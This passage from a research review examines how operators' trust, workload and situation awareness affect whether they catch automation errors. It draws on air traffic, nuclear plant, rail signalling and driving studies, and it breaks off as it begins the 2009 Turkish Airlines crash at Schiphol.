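Some of the apparent influence of trust, workload and awareness may come from ability. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) conducted a meta-analysis for the US Air Force of how lasting personal characteristics relate to performance with automation. Among mental abilities, the strongest average correlations with performance were 0.52 for spatial ability, 0.43 for working memory (the capacity to hold and process information during a task) and 0.33 for self-rated control of attention. All three are larger than the average correlation between awareness and performance.

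Personality mattered less, and its effect depended on the task. Conscientious people did somewhat better at monitoring (correlation of 0.19) but very slightly worse at multitasking (−0.07). Attention to detail may help someone watch a single display but slow them down when they have to watch four.

These figures come from different sets of studies with different measures of performance, so they can't show whether ability matters more than an operator's state. Brady and colleagues found too few comparable studies to estimate how personal characteristics relate to workload, complacency or awareness. They mentioned a few studies in which changes in a person's awareness predicted changes in the same person's performance.

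Within-person evidence is preferable because controllers differ in ability. A less able controller will probably find the same traffic harder, report a higher workload and miss more conflicts. Comparing controllers with one another would then link workload to misses even if workload did no harm. Comparing a controller with their own average largely avoids this, because ability hardly changes in 90 minutes. This better-controlled comparison showed the larger effect in the 2025 group with the lower-degree aid, where each extra point of workload divided the odds of a catch by 2.02 within people and by 1.21 between them.

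### Trust, workload and awareness compared

| State | Source | Did it measure failure response? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Griffiths and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, speed | A rise slowed people with average or high trust |
| Trust | The 2025 follow-up | Yes, accuracy and speed | A rise multiplied the odds of a catch by 1.36, with no effect on speed |
| Trust | Patton | No, use and monitoring | Correlations of 0.15 with use and −0.31 with monitoring |
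| Trust | Ranes and colleagues | No, use | No effect found in 17 aviators |
| Workload | Griffiths and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, speed | No effect |
| Workload | The 2025 follow-up | Yes, accuracy and speed | A rise divided the odds of a catch by 1.75, with no effect on speed |
| Workload | Ranes and colleagues | No, use | Busier aviators accepted more prompts to use automation |
| Awareness | Bakdash and colleagues | No, general performance | Average correlation of 0.26 |
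| Awareness | *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* | No, general performance | Moderate positive association |

Workload has the best direct evidence of the three, but it comes from one experiment with students, and an earlier experiment by the same group found no effect. The evidence on trust is too inconsistent to say whether higher trust helps or harms. Situation awareness has the most studies but no result for failure response. Ranking it against workload would therefore mean comparing a correlation with general performance to a change in the odds of catching an error.

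The next step would be to measure trust, workload and situation awareness in one experiment, but measuring awareness may change it. To find out whether a controller is aware of a developing conflict, an experimenter has to ask about the aircraft involved, and the question may draw attention to them. Asking only about other aircraft avoids this problem but may not reveal whether the controller has noticed the conflict. An experimenter could ask about the conflicting pair in a random half of cases and compare how often controllers catch the conflict with and without the question. This would show how much the questions improve detection, but it would require many more participants or failures.

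## Simulator studies with professional operators

Most participants so far have been students with an hour or two of practice. Professionals know their equipment and have seen some of its faults, so they may handle automation errors better. But their systems are more complicated and fail less often, which could make errors harder to catch. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis of the routine-failure trade-off included anyone but students. Only two of those four clearly tested people on their own kind of work, one with airline pilots and one with air traffic controllers.

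### Air traffic controllers with an imperfect aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected aircraft conflicts in a simulation of airspace where controllers and pilots share decisions. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

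The harm is less certain than the benefit. Endsley, discussing the experiment in 2024, put the number of controllers at 20 and gave p-values of 0.01 for the reliable aid's benefit and 0.14 for the unreliable aid's harm. With so few people and one critical conflict, even a large difference can produce a p-value like that. Suppose six controllers caught the conflict only by hand, one caught it only with the aid, and the other 13 did equally well both ways. The catch rate would be 25 percentage points higher by hand. But if the aid really made no difference, the seven who differed would still split six to one or more unevenly with a probability of

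2 × (1 + 7) ÷ 2⁷ = 0.125.

The meta-analysis counted this experiment as a tie, with a correlation of zero. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore list it among the studies that show no effect of degree of automation, while Endsley counts it as support for the trade-off. The difference was in the predicted direction with a p-value of 0.14, which is weak support for the trade-off and not evidence that the effect is absent.

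### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

The main evidence against the trade-off comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which appeared online in 2019. They studied licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the working of an entire nuclear plant. The experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway, according to their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

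Eight crews of three each worked through procedures on a computerised system, using a manual version and three degrees of automation. Each run began with a periodic test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which the crew spent about half an hour opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves had shut. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The best response was to close a separate block valve.

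A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then activated the pressure relief system. With a relief valve stuck open, the plant could cool too fast and lose coolant unless the crew closed the block valve quickly. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system and exposed the stuck valve again. The experimenters randomly assigned four variants of this scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to the four degrees of automation.

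More automation had no significant effect on the crews' response times, task performance or workload. Awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. But the operators felt that they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and had more out-of-the-loop problems.

Jamieson and Skraaning give F-values for these three effects, which can be converted to a common measure called partial eta squared:

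η² = 3F ÷ (3F + 63).

It is the share of the variation that goes with the degree of automation, once stable differences between operators have been removed.

| Measure | With more automation | F(3, 63) | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Rated out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | 5.12 | 0.20 |

Awareness shows the smallest effect of the three when all are calculated the same way. The 0.30 that Jamieson and Skraaning report for awareness comes from a narrower test for a linear increase.

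The p-value for awareness was also borderline, at 0.05, and is probably too low. The analysis appears to have treated the 22 people as independent, since the figure of 63 fits 22 people who each gave four sets of answers ((22 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 63). But members of the same crew saw the same events and talked to each other, so their answers were not independent.

### Objections to the nuclear experiment

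Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of the four writers had also worked on the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each one in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The most obvious objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so the nuclear data could test only the failure half of the trade-off. An earlier experiment in the same Halden research programme, at a simulator of the French utility EDF, included routine work. Jamieson and Skraaning report that participants did this work more efficiently with automated procedures, and that the degree of automation had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. Participants worked alone and did not have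 to use the automated system. The statistics are consistent with a sample of six, which is too small to rule out worse performance after failures.

Wickens and colleagues raised the same problem about the eight nuclear crews. If a higher degree of automation slowed crews by 30 seconds on average, and the slowdown had a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews, an experiment comparing two degrees of automation in eight crews would detect the effect only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 34 crews.

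Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that statistical power may have been low for response time and task performance. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the power to 0.94. The effects were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely, but power is always calculated for an assumed effect size, and if the same crews supplied the extra data, the sample of crews was no bigger. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, suggested in 2024 that researchers use Bayes factors for such results. These compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, so they can distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

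Researchers disagree about whether the questions put to the crews measured situation awareness. After each run, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, from 1 to 6, and the experimenters scored whether each rating agreed with process experts' judgement. Wickens and colleagues objected that knowing which readings matter is partly general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added in 2024 that operators who answer at the end may have worked out by then what was happening, even if they did not understand it when the valve stuck.

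The experimenters used importance ratings partly because they did not want to freeze the simulator and interrupt the crew. They had previously measured awareness by tracking where operators looked, but scoring the eye movements by hand took too long, so they designed the ratings to capture some of the same thing. In two studies, the eye-tracking measure had correlated with a test of factual questions at about 0.5 in absolute value, which supports the ratings only indirectly. The experimenters also complained that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. The complaint is fair, because the meta-analysts inferred awareness from the acceptance of wrong diagnoses in at least one experiment, but it does not make the ratings a better measure.

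Operators do not always have better situation awareness when nuclear procedures are automated. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. At the high level of automation, performance was good and workload was lower, but situation awareness was also lower. The trade-off predicts this pattern for routine work and awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning gave the operators' own ratings little weight because performance had not changed and because operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Wickens and colleagues replied that these ratings addressed the research question most directly. Loft agreed, arguing that experienced operators know when an extra demand would be more than they can manage. The ratings can't show that crews would have failed, but they showed the clearest effects in the experiment, and anyone who accepts the awareness result at p = 0.05 should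 find them hard to dismiss.

Endsley also doubted that the valve failure surprised anyone after the first run, since a relief valve stuck open in all four. The experimenters answered that the remedy was far from obvious, since some crews never found the block valve, and others found it late or did not use it again in the next scenario. The experimenters had also randomised the order of conditions, which prevents a systematic advantage for any one degree of automation. Even so, three of the four runs tested how crews deal with a type of fault they had met before, which limits what the experiment shows.

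A more basic disagreement is about what would count as evidence against the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction, so realistic experiments that do not find the effect are evidence against it. Endsley reads it as saying that more automation makes problems more likely, by an amount that depends on other factors, such as competing tasks and display design. Endsley's reading is more plausible but harder to refute. Unless its supporters say in advance which factors should remove the effect, they can explain away any experiment that does not find it.

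### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues also argued that the experiment tested a plant fault instead of an automation failure. The stuck valve was part of the plant, whereas the experimenters varied the degree of automation in the procedure system. A fair test would have made the procedure system stop, recommend a wrong step or omit a critical fact. If automation helps crews manage plant faults and works correctly, there is no reason to expect more of it to make crews worse at managing those faults.

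Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, they drew on aviation events in which automation did what its designers intended but still left the crew in trouble, for example because it received faulty data. They proposed a taxonomy of failure mechanisms that researchers could use to build more realistic scenarios. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a conflict detector.

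| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | An isolated part of the automation, such as its program, hardware or power supply | A programming fault makes the detector skip a pair of aircraft |
| Systemic automation failure | The way the automation works with the sensors, equipment and other automation around it | A faulty height reading makes a real conflict look safe |
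| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The match between the design and what people can follow | The detector enters a mode that ignores climbing aircraft, and nothing on the screen shows it |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | Use, training or policy | A controller who never had training on the detector switches it off by accident |

Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures, though she rejected most of their other conclusions. The valve stopped the automated procedure from continuing, so the crews lost some of their automation, whatever the cause. This was closer to an automation breakdown than to an automation error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether professionals notice when a procedure system gives wrong output with no sign of a problem.

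The taxonomy sorts failures by mechanism, not by what the operator sees, so it does not settle this kind of question alone. A power failure and a programming fault are both elementary failures, but the first may set off an alarm while the second leaves a normal-looking screen. Loft also found that categories overlap, since a detector that misses conflicts might count as an elementary failure or, because it gives misleading support, as an interaction breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the two kinds of failure can affect operators similarly and still have different origins.

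Endsley mainly objected that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to the taxonomy's different failure mechanisms. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded this and said that new Halden experiments were testing how crews respond to systemic failures. Until there are results, the taxonomy is most useful for identifying the kinds of failure that experiments leave out. For example, Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from research on driving automation into its categories and found only two studies with a systemic failure.

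### Failures that operators can learn to expect

Loft raised a related problem that applies to his own experiments. Researchers usually give each participant a fixed number of failures at random points, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and people who work with a system for years learn when it is likely to need help.

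Knowing where automation tends to fail could help controllers catch many more of its errors. Suppose a conflict detector has passed 1,000 pairs of aircraft as safe, but 20 of them are actually in conflict. The controller has time to check 100 pairs, and a check always reveals a conflict. If the detector's misses are random, the controller will find about 2 of the 20. But if 18 of the misses are among the 100 pairs that include a climbing aircraft, a controller who knows about this weakness can check those pairs and find 18.

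Random failures remove this advantage. They also limit how much trust can help, because operators can at best match their trust to the average failure rate. The railway signallers described earlier trusted their route-setting system in normal running but not during disruption, which is far more useful than a single level of trust. A rating of overall trust would not capture this difference, which may be one reason why such ratings predict so little in the laboratory. Testing this would require an experiment that varies how predictable failures are.

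People do not always learn a pattern, even when they could. The nuclear crews faced a stuck relief valve in every scenario, but some of them did not apply the same remedy each time.

Loft also pointed out that most experiments, including the nuclear one, present several failures in a session. People often miss the first failure and then do better, so a realistic test needs failures that are rare and tied to particular circumstances. These aims conflict in a short experiment because participants cannot learn a pattern from one failure. Researchers could avoid this conflict by testing professionals who already know a system's weaknesses from work, provided that the simulator reproduces the same system.

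### Rail signallers during a platform closure

In *Impact of Automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers used a training simulator that worked like their own workstation and ran part of their usual timetable.

Each signaller worked for half an hour with each of three levels of automation. In the manual condition, they set every route themselves. With auto-routes, the system sent each arriving train along a preset path unless the signaller changed it. At the highest level, ARS used the timetable to choose routes and resolved conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes, the experimenters announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it.

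The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable. Observers timed what the signallers were doing. They counted sitting back while watching the screens as passive monitoring.

| Automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after | Performance score | Passive monitoring in 15 minutes (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
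| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 84.8 | 365 |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 81.8 | 236 |
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75.2 | 22 |

The monitoring figures are averages of the normal and disrupted periods. Automation reduced workload throughout, even during the disruption, when it still set routes for trains elsewhere. But the closure raised workload by 1.9 points with ARS, compared with about 1.1 in the other two conditions. A signaller's workload just before a disruption therefore poorly predicts their workload while handling it, particularly with a high degree of automation. This matters for research that uses earlier ratings to predict how people respond to failures.

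With ARS, the signallers did much less passive monitoring after the closure and watched more actively. This looks more like a sensible division of effort than complacency. Posture is only a rough sign of attention, though, because someone who sits back may still be checking the trains carefully.

The signallers also corrected the automation indirectly. They placed electronic reminders, which are meant to protect a section of track, to stop ARS from using routes they didn't want. They spent about 14 seconds per period on reminders with ARS and no more than 3 in the other conditions. Balfe and colleagues say that signallers commonly steer ARS this way. A study that counted only how often operators switched the automation off would miss these corrections.

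The results don't show how well the signallers caught errors. ARS could not be relied on to make the right decision during the closure, but the signallers often forced its choices before it could go wrong. The experimenters did not measure its reliability. The simulator gave one performance score for the whole half-hour, so they could not separate normal running from disruption or compare performance after the closure with workload before it. They also did not measure situation awareness, because no validated test of it existed for signalling.

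The higher scores with automation are reasonably convincing evidence that it improved performance over the half-hour as a whole. Scores with ARS and auto-routes did not differ significantly, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. ARS scores varied least between signallers (standard deviation 1.9, compared with 5.0 for auto-routes), so this most complex system may have helped mainly by making performance more consistent.

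### What six signallers or eight crews can show

Six signallers were enough to establish that automation lowered workload, because each served as their own comparison and the differences were large. Small expert studies can also reveal methods that students would not know, such as constraining ARS with reminders. But these studies are much weaker evidence that something does not happen. If all eight nuclear plant crews in a study caught an error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 percent, because eight crews with that miss rate would all catch it about one time in 20.

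These studies are even weaker at showing which operators will do well. With six people, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and with eight it has to exceed 0.71. Researchers would need about 114 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, which is the average correlation between situation awareness and general performance. Balfe and colleagues struggled to recruit six because the signal box was short of staff.

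To get round the shortage of professional participants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, with designs that balanced realism against laboratory control. Researchers can recruit enough novices to estimate moderate effects, but novices lack years of experience with a system's weak points, so researchers would still need to check whether the effects hold for professionals.

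Recent work has paid more attention to trust, which was not among the measures reported for the nuclear crews or the signallers. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examined how the level of automation affects workload and trust. The US Army's 2026 experiment with aviators covered trust, workload and situation awareness, although its multitasking test was much simpler than a working cockpit.

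None of these studies both measured trust, workload and situation awareness shortly before an automation error and recorded whether the professional then caught it. Repeated measurements would make better use of a small group, since researchers could compare each operator with their own average, as in the student air traffic experiments. But that requires several errors per operator, and after the first one professionals will be looking for the next.

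## Driving simulator and test-track studies

Researchers can recruit drivers far more easily than nuclear operators or signallers. Drivers also have years of practice at the task they may have to take back, but they usually get no training in the automation. Macquarie University psychologist Ben Morrison, interviewed in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), points out that pilots may have several minutes to find and fix a problem, whereas drivers have seconds.

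The engineering body SAE International classifies driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may do something else, such as read, but must take over when the car signals the need.

These levels lead to two kinds of experiment. In most level 3 experiments, the car detects that it is reaching a limit and issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message, so the driver knows at once that something is wrong. In a silent-error experiment, the car keeps driving without a warning, for example towards an object it can't detect. Some researchers call this a "system limitation" if the manual mentions it and a "silent failure" only if the car malfunctions. Both count as automation errors in this report.

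A driver who meets a silent error avoids a crash only if

s + w + a < T

where s is the time to see and recognise the hazard, w is the time spent waiting to find out whether the car will deal with it, a is the time to steer or brake clear, and T is the time until impact. If T is 3 seconds, s is 0.8 and a is 1.2, the driver can afford to wait for less than a second. Poor awareness lengthens s, and trust lengthens w. A takeover request removes most of w and prompts the driver to look for the hazard. Experiments with requests therefore mainly test how quickly people can get back to driving, while silent errors are a harder test of trust and awareness.

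### Taking over on request

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver intervenes. The 520 mean takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The table shows the average effect of each change on takeover time in studies that compared the two conditions directly.

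| Change | Effect on takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
| Request with sound instead of visual only | −1.41 |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. The estimated effect of a handheld device also depends on the analysis. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a single model to all 520 averages, holding a device multiplied takeover time by about 1.26. In an urgent situation with an expected time of 2.15 seconds, that adds 0.56 seconds, less than half the figure in the table. There is little doubt that holding a device slows takeover, though. Another meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, also found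 slower takeovers after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road.

A slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gave average takeover times for the four most common amounts of available time:

| Time available (seconds) | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
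| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so but still had more time left at the end. They may have used the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they think they need to, and advise designers not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself. Some studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

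Drivers who take back the wheel do not necessarily drive normally right away. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. After the drivers physically took over, their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal. A mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not include this recovery period.

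How much warning drivers need to take over remains unsettled. Zhang and colleagues describe one review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that judged 10 seconds adequate. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) hypothesize about how available time, takeover time and takeover performance are related, but they call their hypothesis a preliminary basis for research.

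### What the averages leave out

Takeover requests made drivers respond 0.58 seconds faster in studies that directly compared conditions with and without them. Across all 520 averages, however, the mean was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds, based on only 34 averages). This is probably because experimenters mostly leave out the request at level 2, where drivers should already be watching the road and are less likely to have another task.

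Average takeover times also exclude drivers who never responded. If eight drivers out of ten take over in 2.5 seconds and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, the average is still 2.5 seconds. This omission is serious for silent errors, where the main danger is that the driver never responds.

Repeated testing probably also makes the average takeover times too low for a driver's first takeover, which may be the one that matters on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time.

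### Drivers who looked at the road and still crashed

Much research on monitoring assumes that a driver watching the road will act when a hazard appears. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this assumption with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each person supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another car, at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around a stationary object, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable model of a car. Drivers could glimpse the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact.

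In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver about the object. Sixteen drivers read a manual that described the car's limitations and the driver's responsibility. The other 60 were told in classroom training that the car did not detect objects on the road. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away too much, and 30 also got one if they took their hands off the wheel.

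| Instruction | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Look at the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom | Look at the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom | Look at the road | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Classroom | Look at the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom | Look at the road and hold the wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road, and all but one of the drivers looked ahead throughout the last two seconds, but this was not enough to prevent the crashes.

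The evidence on reminders to hold the wheel is weaker. Nine of the 30 drivers who got this reminder crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers who didn't. With groups this small, the reminder could have reduced the crash rate by as much as 16 percentage points or increased it by as much as 29. It may help more when the error is in the steering. In an experiment by Llaneras and others, drivers who had to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to look at the road responded better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

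Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to wrong expectations. Many of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it wasn't going to act. One of them had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it.

Some drivers may have crashed simply because they did not see the object. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved, although they had been facing it while it was visible. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" in the life-support experiment, where students opened the right readings but misreported them. Victor and colleagues mention this kind of blindness as an alternative explanation, but they favour the explanation that the drivers had wrong expectations.

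Where drivers looked also mattered. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, 6 of the 16 who crashed looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. The experiments show that looking at the road is not sufficient, but they give no reason to stop reminding drivers to do it.

An earlier error did not seem to make drivers more careful. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. In the laboratory, experiencing a failure did make people more careful. But this car eventually steered back by itself if the driver did not intervene, so some drivers may have learned that it could correct its own mistakes.

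The 28 percent is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, with staff in the car, and some thought hitting the object would probably not be dangerous. Nobody drove the route manually for comparison, so the experiments can't show how many of the crashes were due to automation.

### Trust and the delay before acting

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed videos of the same 76 drivers to see when each reacted. They also grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the object.

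| Trust in the car | Drivers | Crashes | Median time from steering to reaching the object (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 | 1.10 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | – |
| Low | 26 | 0 | 1.91 |

Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, when the car was roughly 7.5 seconds from the object. But those with high trust steered 0.8 seconds later than those with low trust, when the car was about 16 metres closer to it. This delay would be expected if trust lengthens w, the time drivers spend waiting for the car to act.

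More than half of the drivers with high trust still avoided the object. They seem to have shown surprise earlier than those who crashed, although the difference did not meet Pipkorn and colleagues' strict significance threshold. If the difference is real, the drivers who crashed ran out of time partly because they trusted the automation and partly because they recognized the problem late.

Pipkorn and colleagues describe an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others that also supports the waiting explanation. The experiment compared adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car in front, with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect help.

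The test-track data are weaker evidence that trust caused the crashes, because drivers rated their trust only afterwards. Drivers who had just steered around a bag may have concluded that they hadn't trusted the car much, while those who had hit it may have cited trust to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. In the air traffic experiments, where people rated their trust before each missed conflict, the link was much less consistent.

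### Workload and attention with partial automation

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. They found no significant difference in workload between level 2 automation and driving by hand. This result doesn't support the idea that partial automation makes driving too undemanding, which should lower workload. But drivers using the automation were more likely to look away from the road and to take up other activities, such as using a phone.

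Some of the averaged studies reported lower workload under automation, and at least one reported higher. The average also combines ratings, bodily signals and reaction tests, which often give different results. The average is therefore some evidence against a large general drop in workload, but it doesn't show that workload stays the same for every driver.

Workload seems to fall when drivers no longer have to watch the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), a review of 32 studies, found an average workload rating of 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with highly automated driving, in which the car steers and warns the driver when to take over. When researchers gave drivers tasks on an in-car screen, those in highly automated cars completed 2.6 times as many as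 manual drivers.

Situation awareness depended on how drivers used the attention that automation freed. De Winter and colleagues found that awareness could be better than in manual driving when drivers were told or motivated to look for objects around them, but was worse when they were doing something else. This fits the theory that complacency comes from attention moving to other tasks. Awareness can therefore worsen even when workload ratings stay the same, since a driver who steers and one who supervises the car while texting might report the same load.

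### Awareness that drivers overrate

The Macquarie University experiment that Downes describes compared how drivers rated their own awareness with how they responded to hazards. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their awareness higher but travelled farther before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. The result is another reason not to measure awareness by self-ratings.

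The researchers interpret the late reactions as poor hazard recognition, but drivers may instead have recognised the hazard and waited for the car to respond. Eye tracking can help separate these explanations. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator experiment, drivers using automation made their first manoeuvre later than manual drivers and with less time left before a collision. The researchers found only an isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspect it was a false positive. Late action after a timely look is consistent with the test-track results, though looking at a hazard doesn't prove that the driver understood the danger.

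Some researchers hope to detect drivers' poor situation awareness while the car is moving. For *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) recorded participants' heart activity, skin conductance and eye movements during two simulated drives of about 15 minutes each. All four takeover requests were correct in one drive, while in the other the car issued one false request and missed one real hazard. Participants played a version of Tetris while the car drove, and rated their awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds.

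A computer model trained on these recordings and on driver characteristics predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.78. Its average error was 0.71 points, which is large for a four-point scale. More fundamentally, the model predicts drivers' own ratings of their awareness. If automation makes drivers overrate their awareness, as the Macquarie experiment suggests, even a model that predicted the ratings perfectly could miss the drivers who most need a warning.

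### Trust before the error, and the errors not tested

Four of the driving experiments show how hard it is to combine a silent error with trust ratings taken beforehand. In one of them, reported in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people searched for letters on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove them towards occasional stopped vehicles.

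| Experiment | Silent error? | When drivers gave their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | Yes | Trust, after the event |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Yes, one missed request | Trust, after each drive |
| Petersen and colleagues | One drive had no spoken warnings, but the car braked in an emergency | Trust, after each drive |
| Schwarz and colleagues | No, the car always asked when it needed the driver | Comfort, 18 times during the drives |

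Schwarz and colleagues used comfort as a rough substitute for trust. Some drivers were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable and then levelled off, and others grew more comfortable throughout. The timing of a single rating could therefore change which drivers appear most trusting. Adding an unannounced automation error to this design would let researchers compare each driver's response to the error with their comfort rating just before it.

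They would also need to know why trust was high, because the same trust rating could predict a good response in one car and a crash in another. In Petersen and colleagues' experiment, spoken messages about the stopped vehicles gave drivers useful information, which raised their trust and helped them do better on the touchscreen task. On the test track, however, many drivers trusted a car that had given them no sign of what it could not detect.

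Both of these experiments, like many others, used an obstacle in the car's path. Drivers may respond differently to other errors, such as steering and braking faults or the systemic failures that Kanaan and Donmez found to be rare in driving research. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the car crossed into the oncoming lane on a bend or braked for no reason. Drivers who have learned to watch for obstacles that the car might miss could still be unprepared for it to brake on an empty road.

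## Accident investigations, incident reports and workplace studies

Accidents can combine an unannounced automation error, an operator with long experience of the system and real danger. No experiment described so far combined all three. Recorders also preserve much of what the operator did in the final minutes, sometimes including where they looked. But operators don't rate their trust or workload just before an accident, so investigators have to infer these states from recordings and interviews, and may be too quick to infer them from the fact that an accident happened.

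### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died and 120 were injured, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010). The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737 and was training the first officer, who was flying the aircraft.

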